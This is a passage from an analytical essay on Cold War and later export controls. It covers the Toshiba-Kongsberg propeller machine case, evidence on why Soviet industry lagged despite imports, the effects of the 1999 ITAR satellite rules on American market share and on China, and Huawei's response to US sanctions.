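Nobody outside the deal seems to have noticed it at first. The deal came to light because Wako Koeki dismissed Kumagai, the manager of its Moscow office. By the Japanese account, he demanded money to keep quiet, and when nobody paid, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials maintained that they had worked it out from a series of clues, but even if they had, the machines had already been running for over a year.

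Japan's government was slow to act on the letter, and Norway's was sceptical when American officials raised the matter in January 1987. The Norwegian police then found that Kongsberg had illegally sold the Soviet Union more than 100 controllers since 1974. Most had three axes, only one more than the limit, but three orders were for five- or nine-axis systems. Wicken explains that Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy and that many of its engineers thought CoCom existed to protect American industry. Its best products were also the ones it was not allowed to sell.

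The immediate penalties were modest, although American politicians were calling the sale treason against the West. Japan arrested two Toshiba Machine employees and banned the company from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. It stopped C. Itoh from exporting machine tools there for three months and reprimanded Wako Koeki. The chairman and the president of Toshiba itself resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information. Both companies were most afraid of the US Congress, where proposals for sanctions had almost unanimous support. Sanctions threatened Toshiba's US sales of at least $2.3 billion a year, far more than the $17.4 million order was worth.

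Fear of losing the American market seems to have improved enforcement in Japan. The government raised the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five and planned to more than double its staff of 34 licensing inspectors. Nearly three years later, the National Academies judged that Japan was committed to far more rigorous controls than it had ever had.

### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

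Western navies tracked Soviet submarines by sound, and carefully shaped propellers make less noise. One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had advanced Soviet propellers by seven to ten years and would cost the United States $25 to $30 billion in new anti-submarine equipment. Senator Jesse Helms told Congress that NATO could hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away before the sale but from only ten miles after it.

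The technical evidence that Wicken collected is much less alarming. Soviet submarines had been getting gradually quieter since the 1960s, and an American admiral responsible for submarine warfare called the recent gains "more evolutionary than revolutionary". Submarine noise comes from the hull and machinery as well as the propeller, and on a nuclear submarine the machinery was probably the loudest. Soviet researchers had published important work on quiet propellers by 1974. Skilled workers could also finish a good propeller by hand, as American yards largely still did.

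The nine-axis machines may not have been used to make submarine propellers. Wrubel reports that American officials came to believe the Soviets were using them for aircraft carriers and the five-axis machines for submarines.

Norwegian experts thought instead that the machines had mattered because they sped up production. Finishing propellers by hand is slow, and with automatic machines the Soviet Union could fit quiet propellers to its roughly 300 submarines much sooner. The Norwegian government took the same position, and it had an obvious interest in a low estimate of the damage. The Pentagon's export control office had the opposite interest, because Congress was considering whether to loosen the rules the office enforced. But the Norwegian argument fits the facts better. The sale gave the Soviets production capacity for something they already knew how to make, which is what Bucy had feared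 from exports of "keystone" equipment.

### What leaked easily and what did not

Documents and single samples were the easiest to obtain, since one copy was often enough and most of the documents were public. Small components also got through in large numbers. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that traders might be shipping as many as 100 million integrated circuits a year to the Soviet bloc. Even if that figure is several times too high, chips were at least as hard to stop as personal computers.

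Large machines were harder to obtain steadily. A trader had to invent a new customer and a new route for each shipment, and might lose half of it on the way. He also had to replace the manufacturer's support. Some traders installed and serviced the equipment themselves, but they could hardly match the engineers who had designed it.

Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg were part of the conspiracy, so the Baltic shipyard got spare parts and help from their own engineers. This also left the shipyard dependent on them. In 1987 Norway ended all support for the equipment Kongsberg had delivered, and Japan's one-year ban on Toshiba Machine covered parts and repairs. If the five years of service on Toshiba's machines began at delivery, the shipyard lost about one year of service to the ban.

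## Why the Soviet Union fell behind: embargo or economic system

When the Soviet Union bought Toshiba's propeller machines, it also bought five years of service from the people who made them. Most Soviet factories had to get Western equipment working with much less help, and many did it badly. After a country buys or steals a technology, its own industry still has to absorb it by putting it into reliable volume production and improving on it.

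The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984), a study of how Soviet industry used legally imported equipment, distinguishes two steps, assimilation and diffusion. Assimilation is a single factory's mastery of the new equipment. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through the rest of the economy, which usually required Soviet machine builders to produce an equivalent. If a chemical works ran an imported British plant at full capacity while every other works in the country still had to import its own, the technology would have been assimilated but not diffused.

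An embargo restricts access, while most of the Soviet trouble with absorption began at home. People who doubt that denial was a main reason for the Soviet lag therefore argue:

1. The Soviet Union got much of the Western technology it sought.
2. It could not produce that technology well.
3. So the embargo made little difference.

Lind and Mastanduno accept the first two steps but do not go as far as the third, calling Soviet economic inefficiency only "perhaps the most important factor" in the lag.

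### What the Soviets could not get

The first premise is true of documents, chips, single samples and even many computers. By the CIA's count, the Soviet Union had legally or illegally imported 1,300 Western computer systems since 1972, including minicomputers, in addition to what its spies and traders obtained.

That is not true of the most powerful machines. The CIA's 1985 report on Soviet computing lists supercomputers and high-performance disks as the most serious hardware deficiencies. Soviet collectors had obtained Western disk systems, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense linked to the drives of military Ryad computers, but they were still looking for the know-how to make good ones. By CoCom's measure, the one Cyber 76 supercomputer that Washington refused to the Soviet weather service could process as much data as about 55 BESM-6s.

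Soviet scientists often complained that the lack of a supercomputer was holding back research in fields such as computational physics. The CIA was also reasonably confident that this lack had blocked, delayed or weakened military systems that needed very fast computers, such as missile defence. Soviet scientists could have used a Cyber 76 as soon as Control Data's engineers installed it, even though Soviet industry might have taken many years to build one.

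### The factory at Yerevan

The Japanese-built memory factory at Yerevan is the best single case for the second premise, because the seller held back so little. The contract even specified a higher capacity than the plated-wire plants in Japan had.

The factory was rated to make 120 million bits a year, or 180 million in 18 months. In its first 18 months it made under 8 million, less than 4.5 percent of capacity. Eight million bits is about one megabyte, the minimum main memory of a single ES-1045, a mid-range Soviet mainframe.

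The poor metals that the CIA blamed came from the factory's Soviet suppliers. A Japanese manager with bad metal could have found another supplier, but a Soviet manager generally had to take what the plan allotted. Still, the Yerevan factory is only one case, and new factories often start slowly. Better metal might also have solved the problem. The Soviet Union already imported silicon for its chips and could perhaps have imported metal too, though the factory would then have depended on foreign suppliers.

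### Slow even with imports

The Soviet chemical industry provides broader evidence because Western companies sold it complete plants for decades. Malcolm Hill and Philip Hanson surveyed 31 such projects in 1978, and the CIA used their results to compare how long each stage took.

| Stage | Soviet Union | West |
|---|---|---|
| From first contract inquiry to the end of negotiations | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |
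| From the end of negotiations to first production | 5.2 years | 2.3–3.0 years |
| Total for an imported plant | 6.7 years | 3.1–3.8 years |
| Soviet development without imports | 15 years | – |

(The last figure comes from a separate survey of 132 projects. It runs from research to full-capacity operation, so it overstates the advantage of importing somewhat.)

A Soviet chemical works thus needed about three years longer than a Western one to start production with the same kind of equipment. If computer factories were equally slow, the Soviet Union would have been about three years behind even without an embargo. Hanson's data showed no improvement over 20 years, although Soviet buyers were gaining experience with the same Western firms.

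Paperwork caused some of the delay, since an import order might need 18 signatures. The officials who negotiated a purchase were often not the people who would use the equipment. For the Kama truck plant, officials bought an expensive automated furnace that the foundry's managers had not requested, and nobody ever installed it. Factories also paid almost nothing for the use of capital, so a manager lost little by leaving a machine in its crate. In 1979 Soviet authorities checked 45 petrochemical complexes and found uninstalled equipment lying unprotected at 24 of them.

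The Soviets had similar problems with software. They imported IBM's Information Management System in 1974 but rejected IBM's offer to send staff to help. They relied on the written instructions, which were incomplete because IBM expected its staff to fill the gaps, and the system never worked well.

According to Lind and Mastanduno, Hanson found that the first wave of imported Western plant also left the Soviet chemical industry dependent on further imports. Some Soviet managers wanted such detailed guidance that they made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. The CIA thought that engineers who had studied a finished Western design, but had not done the design work themselves, would struggle to develop it further.

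The most telling comparison in the CIA study comes from a 1979 study of how soon industry put new inventions to use. After two years, American firms were using 66 percent of the inventions sampled and West German firms 64 percent, while Soviet enterprises were using 23 percent of theirs. CoCom could not keep these inventions from Soviet factories, because they were Soviet. It might have withheld a machine needed to use one, but that could hardly explain so large a difference.

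Defence and energy projects were an important exception. They usually got imported equipment into service promptly, because senior officials released the foreign currency, involved the factory in the negotiations and made sure that deliveries arrived on time. The second premise is therefore weakest for the military industries, which were CoCom's main concern, and equipment left in crates at a fertiliser plant is poor evidence about a missile factory. Even so, the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought that Soviet military industry was much better at basic research than at putting advanced devices into mass production.

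### The CIA's list of causes

The CIA's 1985 report gives nine reasons why the Soviet Union trailed in computers:

- Central planning left factories unable to respond quickly to changes in design, so critical parts ran short.
- Secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had done, and they duplicated work.
- Factories put production quotas ahead of quality.
- Managers had too little to gain from risking a new technology.
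- Design institutes and factories coordinated badly, and some products needed redesigning before a factory could make them.
- Soviet industry was late to use computers in design and manufacturing.
- Officials feared that widespread computers would weaken their control of information.
- Ministries and institutes fought over territory.
- Customers got poor installation, slow maintenance and little chance to report problems.

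The embargo is not on the list, and the rest of the declassified report does not mention CoCom or export controls as a cause, although censors removed some passages. The omission is striking because the Reagan administration was campaigning for tighter controls at the time and would have welcomed evidence that the existing ones worked.

The CIA could still have considered the embargo important. The list explains why Soviet industry performed badly under the conditions it faced, and the embargo had been one of those conditions since 1949. In the same report, the CIA predicted that future Soviet progress would depend heavily on acquiring Western and Japanese hardware and software, legally or illegally, which implies that it thought access mattered.

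The embargo could have worsened one item on the list, the late start in computer-aided design, which the CIA attributes partly to the shortage of good computers. Chip designers needed good computers to design the better chips that computer makers needed. Keeping a VAX out of a Soviet design institute could therefore delay the next generation of Soviet computers as well as the institute's current work.

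### Whether a bad factory makes an embargo worse

People who think the embargo mattered can accept all this evidence and still reject the conclusion, because a country with bad factories needs imports more. On this view, the embargo and the economic system each made the other's effects worse.

The reply is right about finished computers. Suppose Ruritania makes 20 computers a year and would import 60 more without an embargo. Blocking those imports would cut its supply by three-quarters. If it made 100 a year, blocking the same imports would cut its supply by only three-eighths.

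A country that is bad at absorbing foreign technology loses more from a ban on finished machines but less from a ban on production equipment. If Japan had refused to sell the Yerevan plant, the Soviet Union would have lost about 5 million bits of memory a year, judging by the plant's first 18 months. A country that could run the plant properly would have lost 120 million. This counts against Bucy's advice to concentrate on manufacturing know-how, at least when the target is as bad at manufacturing as the Soviet Union was.

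Bucy could answer that know-how improves a country's ability to absorb technology. By 1975, a plant equipped by Fiat was making half of all Soviet passenger cars, and the CIA thought the Soviets could never have expanded their motor industry as they did without Western help. In 1985 the CIA expected that acquiring complete factories or detailed production know-how would let the Soviets narrow a particular gap in computing, "at least temporarily". An embargo that kept out such help could do lasting damage even though the Soviet economy was the underlying problem.

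Moscow itself turned away some of that help. It restricted Western suppliers' visits to the Kama plant and refused to show them drawings of the buildings that would house their machines. It was also short of hard currency. Without CoCom, the Soviet Union would have bought more computers and chip plants, but far fewer than its industry could have used. Many would have gone to people who were not allowed to talk to the manufacturer.

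### Two official estimates from 1985

Two American government reports from the same year seem to conflict on whether the Soviet Union was catching up. In March the CIA forecast that the Soviets would fall further behind in all areas of computer technology. In September the Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6, largely because of Western manufacturing equipment.

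The CIA's estimates of the current lag in memory chips and microprocessors were close to the Pentagon's figure. A talk from the mid-1980s in the CIA's released files describes the same improvement, from a ten-year lag in the mid-1970s to about five years. The two accounts differ mostly because one describes the previous decade and the other forecasts the next few years.

Imported equipment can explain why both were plausible. To cut its lag from 11 years to 5 in a decade, Soviet industry had to make 16 years' worth of American progress in ten. It could do that by filling new buildings with Western machines, which immediately replaced much older methods. But a factory that installs equipment four years behind the best and never upgrades it will be nine years behind after five years. To keep the gain, the Soviets had to keep buying newer equipment or learn to improve what they had.

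By the early 1980s, the gain showed signs of running out. The Soviet copy of Intel's 8080 appeared four years after the original, but the CIA estimated a six-year lag for the copy of the later 8086. The Pentagon report itself warned that the gap might widen, because copying the next chips would require tracing hundreds of thousands of connections and mastering more complicated manufacturing steps. Much like the CIA, it also attributed Soviet dependence on the West to weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, secrecy and isolation.

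If the Pentagon was right about the equipment, Soviet factories absorbed enough of what they acquired to gain several years on the West, which seriously weakens the claim that access mattered little. How much of the estimated six-year gain came from Western machines is uncertain, because the Soviet Union also invested enormous sums of its own and the Pentagon wanted to show that leaks were dangerous. Six years is best read as an upper limit, though even half of that would be a large effect.

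### A test from East Germany

In the working paper *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), the economists Glitz and Meyersson measured the effect of access to foreign technology while holding the economic system constant. They compared industries within East Germany, which all operated under the same kind of central planning but received different amounts of stolen technology.

Glitz and Meyersson's data come from the Stasi, the East German security ministry, whose foreign intelligence branch logged what its informants sent from the West. The database lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords attached to each item to assign the items to 16 industrial sectors. About 100,000 items concerned computers, electronics and office equipment.

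For each sector they calculated total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They then tested whether a larger inflow of stolen information over three years predicted a narrower productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. In simplified form, their equation is:

change in ln(W/E) = ρ × (items ÷ output) + η × (patent gap) − θ × ln(W/E) + sector effects + year effects

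W and E are West and East German productivity in the sector. The patent gap is a proxy for the difference in ordinary research, and the ln(W/E) term on the right is there because sectors that are far behind tend to catch up faster. If spying helped, ρ should be negative. The estimate is −0.049, so a typical increase in spying (one standard deviation) narrowed the gap by about 7 percent over three years.

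The Stasi chose its targets, and if it concentrated on industries that were about to improve anyway, spying would get too much credit. Glitz and Meyersson therefore used only the variation in information that came from informants already in place in 1970 and, in a separate test, the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects. They also checked whether the information the Stasi gathered predicted how 18 other countries' productivity changed relative to West Germany's. It generally did not, as one would expect, since East Germany was not sharing what it stole with those countries.

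In the final version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper put this relative productivity at about 35 percent in 1989, so a 13.3 percent loss would have reduced it to about 30 percent. The working paper's estimate of the effect was less than half as large, so the size evidently depends on the method. In computers and electronics, the working paper estimated that East German productivity was 19 percent of the West German level and would have been 15 percent without the spying.

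Access therefore made a difference under central planning, but a much larger one in industries that could use what they got. In the quarter of cases where East Germany was closest to West Germany, the estimated effect per item was about 12 times as large as in the quarter where it was furthest behind. The effect in that bottom quarter was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers in the stronger industries knew enough to apply the stolen information. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the Stasi's technical spying a failure because it drew effort away from East Germany's own research. Glitz and Meyersson's results support part of her argument, since sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, but on balance those sectors' productivity still rose.

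The study has some weaknesses. It covers only sixteen sectors, and it counts a conference paper the same as the plans for a chip. When Glitz and Meyersson separated the items by the Stasi's ratings, the few "very valuable" ones had by far the largest effect, which makes sense. But items rated low in value also seemed to help, while those rated average or "valuable" did not, which is hard to explain.

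The embargo may have set East Germany back considerably more than spying helped it, because free trade would have brought in machines, spare parts and instructors as well as information. But the remaining gap with West Germany was far too wide to blame on CoCom alone. Even with the Stasi's help, East German industry was only about a third as productive as West German industry in 1989. It was also far behind in textiles and clothing, which a strategic embargo had little reason to restrict.

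## Satellite export rules and the American share of the market

Arguments about CoCom mostly concern what happened to the Soviet Union. Argument B also includes the claim that controls push other customers towards foreign rivals, so the seller loses its market. The usual evidence, which Lewis also relies on, is that the American satellite industry's share of the world market fell after commercial satellites came back under ITAR in 1999.

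Customers can leave American suppliers only if a good enough substitute exists elsewhere, a condition called foreign availability. Sometimes a foreign supplier has to create the substitute through design-out, removing American parts from a product so that American export rules no longer apply to it. Under the 1999 rules, a French satellite with one American amplifier needed US permission to go to a Chinese launch site. If the manufacturer replaced that amplifier with a French one, the satellite needed only French permission.

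### From two launch failures to the munitions list

According to The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy*, President Reagan agreed in 1988 to let Chinese rockets launch American-built satellites. Congress suspended these launches after the Tiananmen Square killings, but presidents could waive the ban and repeatedly did. In 1992, licensing for some satellites moved from the State Department, which licenses weapons, to the Commerce Department, which licenses dual-use goods and is usually faster. The remaining satellites moved in 1996.

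A Chinese Long March 2E rocket failed in January 1995, destroying a satellite built by Hughes, and a Long March 3B failed in February 1996, destroying one built by Space Systems/Loral. Insurers wanted an explanation before they would cover more launches. After the second failure, the Chinese launch company invited engineers from Loral, Hughes and other Western companies to form a review committee. Hoffner (2020) points out in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, a CSIS commentary, that no American official took part.

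The committee disagreed with the Chinese explanation and identified two other possible causes. The Defense Department concluded that this very likely led Chinese engineers to the real fault, and members of Congress feared that the same advice could improve China's ballistic missiles. The Commerce Department had approved the transfer of failure analyses, but the State Department held that Commerce had no authority to do so. Loral agreed to pay $20 million in 2002, and Boeing, which had bought Hughes, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003. (Mahon (2008), in *The International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, also counts Lockheed Martin and gives a total of $65 million.)

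In 1998, long before the companies settled, Congress ordered all commercial satellites and their components back under ITAR, effective March 1999, and left the president no discretion to exempt harmless ones. The Defense Department also had to send monitors to most foreign launches, at the company's expense. Launches in NATO countries were exempt from monitoring but still needed an ITAR licence, as did technical conversations with a Canadian customer or an insurer in London.

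The main problem for companies was delay. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) found that the State Department refused only about 1 percent of the industry's licence applications between 2003 and 2006. But the average wait for an agreement to share technical information rose from 52 days to 106, and a company could not begin technical discussions for a bid without that agreement.

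### Designing out American parts

The only other major exporters of communications satellites were in Europe, where governments treated the satellites as ordinary dual-use goods that could be sold to China. With CoCom gone, Washington could no longer veto those sales, but it still controlled exports of the American parts used in European satellites. *The Dilemma of National Security and International Cooperation in Outer Space* (Mineiro, 2011), a doctoral thesis in law, reports that in 1999 virtually every European satellite comparable to an American one contained American technology.

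This arrangement gave European companies a strong reason to replace American parts. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, and a Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005. A European Space Agency study of how ITAR affected its suppliers led to a new version of a star tracker, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing. The new version used French components instead of American ones.

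Design-out hurts component makers first. A customer may leave an American satellite company for one order and come back for the next, but a European manufacturer that has paid to develop its own amplifier has little reason to buy American ones again. Compliance also cost the smallest class of supplier nearly 8 percent of foreign sales, compared with about 1 percent for the large satellite companies. Mineiro found no public figures on American component makers' share of the world market, and the well-known figures for satellites don't cover these companies, which may have suffered the worst of the damage.

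The Obama administration began to review the rules in 2009, and in November 2014 most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's jurisdiction. Many exports to NATO members and close allies no longer needed a licence. But Congress insisted on keeping the ban on China, which covers any amount of American content. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official in charge, explained that "no United States-origin content, regardless of significance" could go there, even inside a foreign satellite. A European company that wanted to sell satellites to China therefore still had to remove every American part.

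### How far the American share fell

The standard case against the 1999 rule runs:

1. The rule made American satellites slower and more expensive to buy.
2. Foreign customers switched to European suppliers.
3. The American share of the market fell.
4. So the rule caused the fall.

The licensing delays are good evidence for the first premise. The third premise is true on every published measure, but the size of the fall in the American share varies a lot. People quote falls from 75 percent to 45, from 83 to 50, and from 63 to 41.

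The first pair of figures comes from a study by the Satellite Industry Association and the consultancy Futron, which a California state agency paid for. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reports that American companies had built an average of 75 percent of the commercial satellites in orbit over the previous decade, and that their share of the market in 2000 was 45 percent. It is odd to compare a decade's average with a single year, especially when so few satellites are sold in a year. The study counted 16 orders in 1998 and 13 in 2000 for Californian makers of geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. Orders for European makers rose from 6 to 16. If those had been the only suppliers, the Californian share would have fallen from 73 percent to 45 percent because Californian makers received three fewer orders and European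 makers ten more.

The second pair of figures comes from The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*, a 2006 essay by Ryan Zelnio. It compares an average for the years before 1999 with the level Zelnio gives for the years after. Satellite Today's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* reports that the figures were repeated at a Washington symposium the same year. Mineiro found that two law journal articles relied on them and that the essay gives no source. A year later Zelnio published different figures in a peer-reviewed journal, with American companies winning about 80 percent of competitive contracts before 1999 and about 60 percent afterwards.

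The Air Force Research Laboratory calculated the third pair from manufacturing revenue. It took the revenue figures from the Satellite Industry Association, which was lobbying to repeal the rule and, as Mineiro complains, did not explain where it got them. The figures include government satellites, and foreign companies had no chance of winning most of those contracts. Two large American scientific satellites alone added an estimated $2.8 billion in the late 1990s.

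The laboratory also counted the commercial communications satellites launched, a better measure of competition. Mineiro cites another count from *Export Controls and the US Defense Industrial Base*, a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses for the Pentagon.

| Measure of the American share | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites in orbit, 1990s; market share, 2000 | 75% | 45% | Los Angeles Times |
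| Commercial satellites, before and after 1999 | 83% | 50% | The Space Review |
| Competitive contracts, before and after 1999 | 80% | 60% | Mineiro, citing Zelnio |
| Revenue, including government satellites, 1996–98 and 2002–05 | 63% | 41% | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Communications satellites launched, 1994–98 and 2002–06 | 84% | 65% | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Geostationary ones only, same years | 72% | 62% | Air Force Research Laboratory |
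| Geostationary ones only, 1995–99 and 1999–2006 | 68% | 58% | Mineiro, citing the Institute for Defense Analyses |

The American share of all communications satellites fell by 19 percentage points, but the American share of geostationary ones fell by only 10. Most of the difference comes from Iridium and Globalstar, two telephone companies that put large fleets of mostly American-built satellites into low orbit in the late 1990s. Those launches would have ended regardless of what Congress did.

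Ten percentage points is probably the best estimate of how far the American share fell in the part of the market where American and European companies competed. Both counts of geostationary satellites give this figure, although they must include many of the same satellites. Each of the three figures usually quoted is more than twice as large.

### What companies said they had lost

The Air Force Research Laboratory's report drew on a survey of 274 companies and business units that the Commerce Department ran in early 2007. The law required all of them to respond, but only 202 did. Those 202 reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales because of ITAR licensing from 2003 to 2006, an average of $588 million a year.

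That was about 1 percent of the industry's revenue but, according to Hoffner, 17 percent of its foreign sales. Satellite manufacturers must have lost more than 1 percent of their own revenue, because most of the industry's revenue came from services such as satellite television, which seldom needed an ITAR licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) reports a much bigger survey, with 3,780 responses from companies, universities and government agencies. Of the 995 respondents that had used the export control system for space products, 35 percent reported losing sales between 2009 and 2012. They gave the size of their losses by choosing from a list of dollar ranges. The bureau added up the bottom of each range to get $988 million, and the top to get $2 billion. Two organisations chose the highest range, over $100 million, so they account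 for about a fifth of the lower total.

The second estimate works out at $247 million to $500 million a year. This is lower than the first, even though the survey covered many more organisations and the Commerce Department's controls as well as ITAR. The harm may have been shrinking, but the questions differed too much to be sure.

Both totals are what companies believed they had lost. A sales manager who loses a contract to a French rival may not know why, and it is easier to blame an export rule than the company's own product. Some companies also lost sales because they misunderstood the rules. One found the regulations too hard to interpret and refused to sell magnets to a Canadian firm, even though the firm had assured it that the magnets were not controlled.

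But the first survey left out opportunities that companies never pursued. Satellite executives told Zelnio that American manufacturers had declined to bid for three to six contracts outside China since 1999 because they expected trouble with ITAR. The Aerospace Industries Association, a lobby group that wanted the rule changed, put the total loss at $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, according to Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. That is more than three times the annual rate in the first survey.

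### Hoffner's objections

Hoffner thinks the whole story is overstated and gives five reasons.

The industry's statistics record revenue in the year a satellite is launched, often three years or more after the customer ordered it. Many of the satellites in the 1996–98 figures were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR still applied to most of them, and the first "ITAR-free" satellite did not appear in the figures until 2005. Hoffner adds that commercial satellites were outside ITAR for only about three years between 1976 and 1999, so the years before 1999 can't be treated as a period without ITAR.

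The American share of revenue had already dropped to 52 percent in 1999–2001, when many of the satellites being launched had been ordered before the rule took effect. The geostationary share had dropped from 72 percent to 66 by then, six points of its ten-point fall. The rule probably did not cause most of that early fall, though it could have caused some of it, since a few satellites take only two years from order to launch. Orders respond faster than launches, and the jump in European orders by 2000 fits the standard argument, although that jump is based on ten satellites.

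Hoffner's point about the earlier ITAR years is weaker. The 1999 law added monitors and took away the president's discretion, so the rules were stricter than before. Foreign customers also had fewer alternatives in the 1980s. Mineiro reports that European companies did not offer technically competitive satellites until the late 1990s, so customers who disliked ITAR in 1985 may have had to accept it. By 2000 they could buy from Alcatel instead.

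Another of Hoffner's explanations is the dot-com crash, which hurt American satellite makers' customers at home. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, Teledesic cancelled its planned fleet, and half a million American telecommunications workers lost their jobs in two years. The crash does not explain everything, because American companies were losing share in a market of roughly constant size. The Air Force Research Laboratory's figures imply that worldwide manufacturing revenue stayed at about $10 billion a year throughout.

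Studies critical of ITAR generally used figures that ended before 2009, when the American share was already returning to its old level. In 2013, with the rule still in force, the share reached 69 percent, the highest on record. Hoffner concedes that it might have been even higher without ITAR.

The recovery counts against the claim that America permanently lost its market because of the rule. But the 69 percent comes from the same kind of revenue figures that Hoffner criticises. According to Mineiro, the same industry association put the American share at about 30 percent in 2008. Since the share more than doubled in five years with no change in the rule, it must depend heavily on which satellites are launched each year. It is therefore poor evidence of how much harm ITAR did, if any.

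Hoffner's fourth objection concerns the "ITAR-free" satellites. A State Department investigation found that the most profitable of them, the Spacebus 4000, had contained controlled American parts all along. Several American companies, including Aeroflex, a supplier in New York, had not obtained the necessary licences and later paid fines. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had abandoned the line. When the reform took effect in 2014, almost nobody was selling "ITAR-free" satellites.

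Finding American parts in the French satellite does not help the American companies that lost orders, because customers who believed the label would have bought it anyway. But the case shows less design-out than it appeared to, since Alcatel had replaced fewer American parts than everyone thought and some of its sales to China were leakage. Alcatel gave up the product once the State Department found the parts.

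Finally, Hoffner argues that Europe and China were bound to enter the market. Both wanted satellites for their security and jobs for their engineers, and both built navigation systems to rival America's GPS. This seems right, but American manufacturers faced other pressures too. Boeing and Lockheed Martin had each owned part of a satellite operator that bought only from its parent, and they had to compete for those orders after selling their stakes. The State Department also blamed technical faults in American satellites.

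### Customers who switched

The rule's effect is easier to see in individual orders than in market shares. The Institute for Defense Analyses looked at customers that ordered at least four satellites. Mineiro reports that four of these customers (Apstar, Intelsat, SES Astra and Telesat Canada) had bought only American satellites before 1999 and began buying European ones afterwards.

The clearest case is Telesat, which had bought 15 American satellites but after 1999 bought only from Europe. Its chief executive told a trade magazine in 2003 that "without access to information, it will be hard to buy U.S." Intelsat's director-general said the company was prepared to pay slightly more for a foreign satellite because it had such trouble getting basic information from American bidders. These customers had less reason than American manufacturers to blame ITAR, though a customer might also complain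 to get a better price.

Most large customers did not switch away from American satellites. Intelsat still bought mainly American ones, and Japan's JCSat, which had bought some of its satellites elsewhere before 1999, bought only American ones afterwards. Other supposed examples of switching are doubtful. Zelnio writes that Arabsat chose the European company Astrium in 2003 over Lockheed Martin, "its traditional builder", for fear of export delays, but according to Mineiro, Arabsat had always bought European.

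American companies lost some important customers and nearly all of China's orders because of the rule, but it probably caused less than half of the fall in their market share. Argument B's second premise holds up in this case, but the claim that controls make the seller lose its market does not.

### What China was denied

The debate about market share leaves out China, which the rule was meant to restrain by denying it American satellites, American customers for its rockets, and advice from American engineers.

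Zelnio reported in 2006 that Chinese operators had bought no satellites subject to American rules since 1999, but had ordered more than six from European and Israeli companies. By 2001 European geostationary satellites were similar to American ones in power, expected lifetime and number of channels. The rules therefore kept American satellites out of China, but China lost little capability. Some wider space trade also continued. In the 2007 survey, American companies reported about $218 million in sales of space products and services to China over four years, $95 million of it under ITAR.

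Chinese rockets lost more business. In the late 1990s they made seven of the 21 launches for Iridium's first fleet. After 1999 they no longer launched American satellites or European ones with declared American parts. "ITAR-free" satellites brought back some of the business from 2005, until Thales abandoned them. China's launch industry presumably earned less and gained less experience as a result, but it still had the Chinese government as a customer.

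The advice that first alarmed Congress is the hardest part to assess. The Defense Department thought the review committee had helped China find the fault in its rocket. According to the Los Angeles Times, later reports concluded that the leaked information had not significantly helped China's nuclear weapons programme. Both could be true. The rule made it much riskier for American engineers to give such help again, but it could not stop European engineers from giving it. If a Chinese rocket had failed with a French satellite on board, the insurers would have wanted another investigation.

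China meanwhile developed its own large communications satellite, the DFH-4, and by 2006 had sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. Zelnio says these customers feared American export policy. But China would probably have built communications satellites even without the controls, since its government was already ambitious enough in space to launch its first navigation test satellite in 2000. Mineiro expected Chinese operators to prefer Chinese satellites as soon as they were good enough, with or without an embargo. The DFH-4 is therefore probably weaker evidence than it looks for argument B's third premise, that controls spur the target to build substitutes.

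Nobody seems to have measured whether the rule slowed China. In 2020, more than 20 years after Congress passed it, Hoffner listed the question for future research. Hoffner also wrote that China's space programme had been in its infancy in the 1990s and had since advanced rapidly. That makes a crippling effect unlikely, but China might have advanced faster with American parts and customers. The Commerce Department's two surveys collected detailed data from American companies on their lost sales, but could not have measured what China lost.

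## Huawei's phone business under sanctions

The effect of sanctions is much easier to study with Huawei's phones than with China's satellites. Market researchers count the phones every quarter, and anyone can buy one, take it apart and measure the chips. Huawei was also level with the world's best phone makers when the sanctions began, unlike the Soviet computer industry in 1949, so comparing the periods before and after sanctions is far more informative for Huawei.

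### What each rule cut off

At the start of 2019 Huawei sold about as many phones as Apple. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the Kirin processors in its phones, and TSMC manufactured the best of these chips in Taiwan. The phones ran Google's Android operating system and contained some American parts.

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, so American companies needed a licence to supply it. Huawei went on using the core of Android, which is free to anyone, but Google stopped providing its services for new Huawei models, which came without its app store, Gmail, Maps or YouTube. This hardly mattered to buyers in China, which blocks Google's services anyway, but it mattered a great deal to buyers in countries such as Spain. Until August 2020, a temporary licence let Google keep updating the phones that Huawei had already sold.

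Huawei found American parts easier to replace than Google. It declared its phones "America-free" before the end of 2019, according to *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made* (Amir, 2026). Huawei designed out the American parts, as happened with the European satellites, but it did so within months because Asian suppliers already made most of what it needed.

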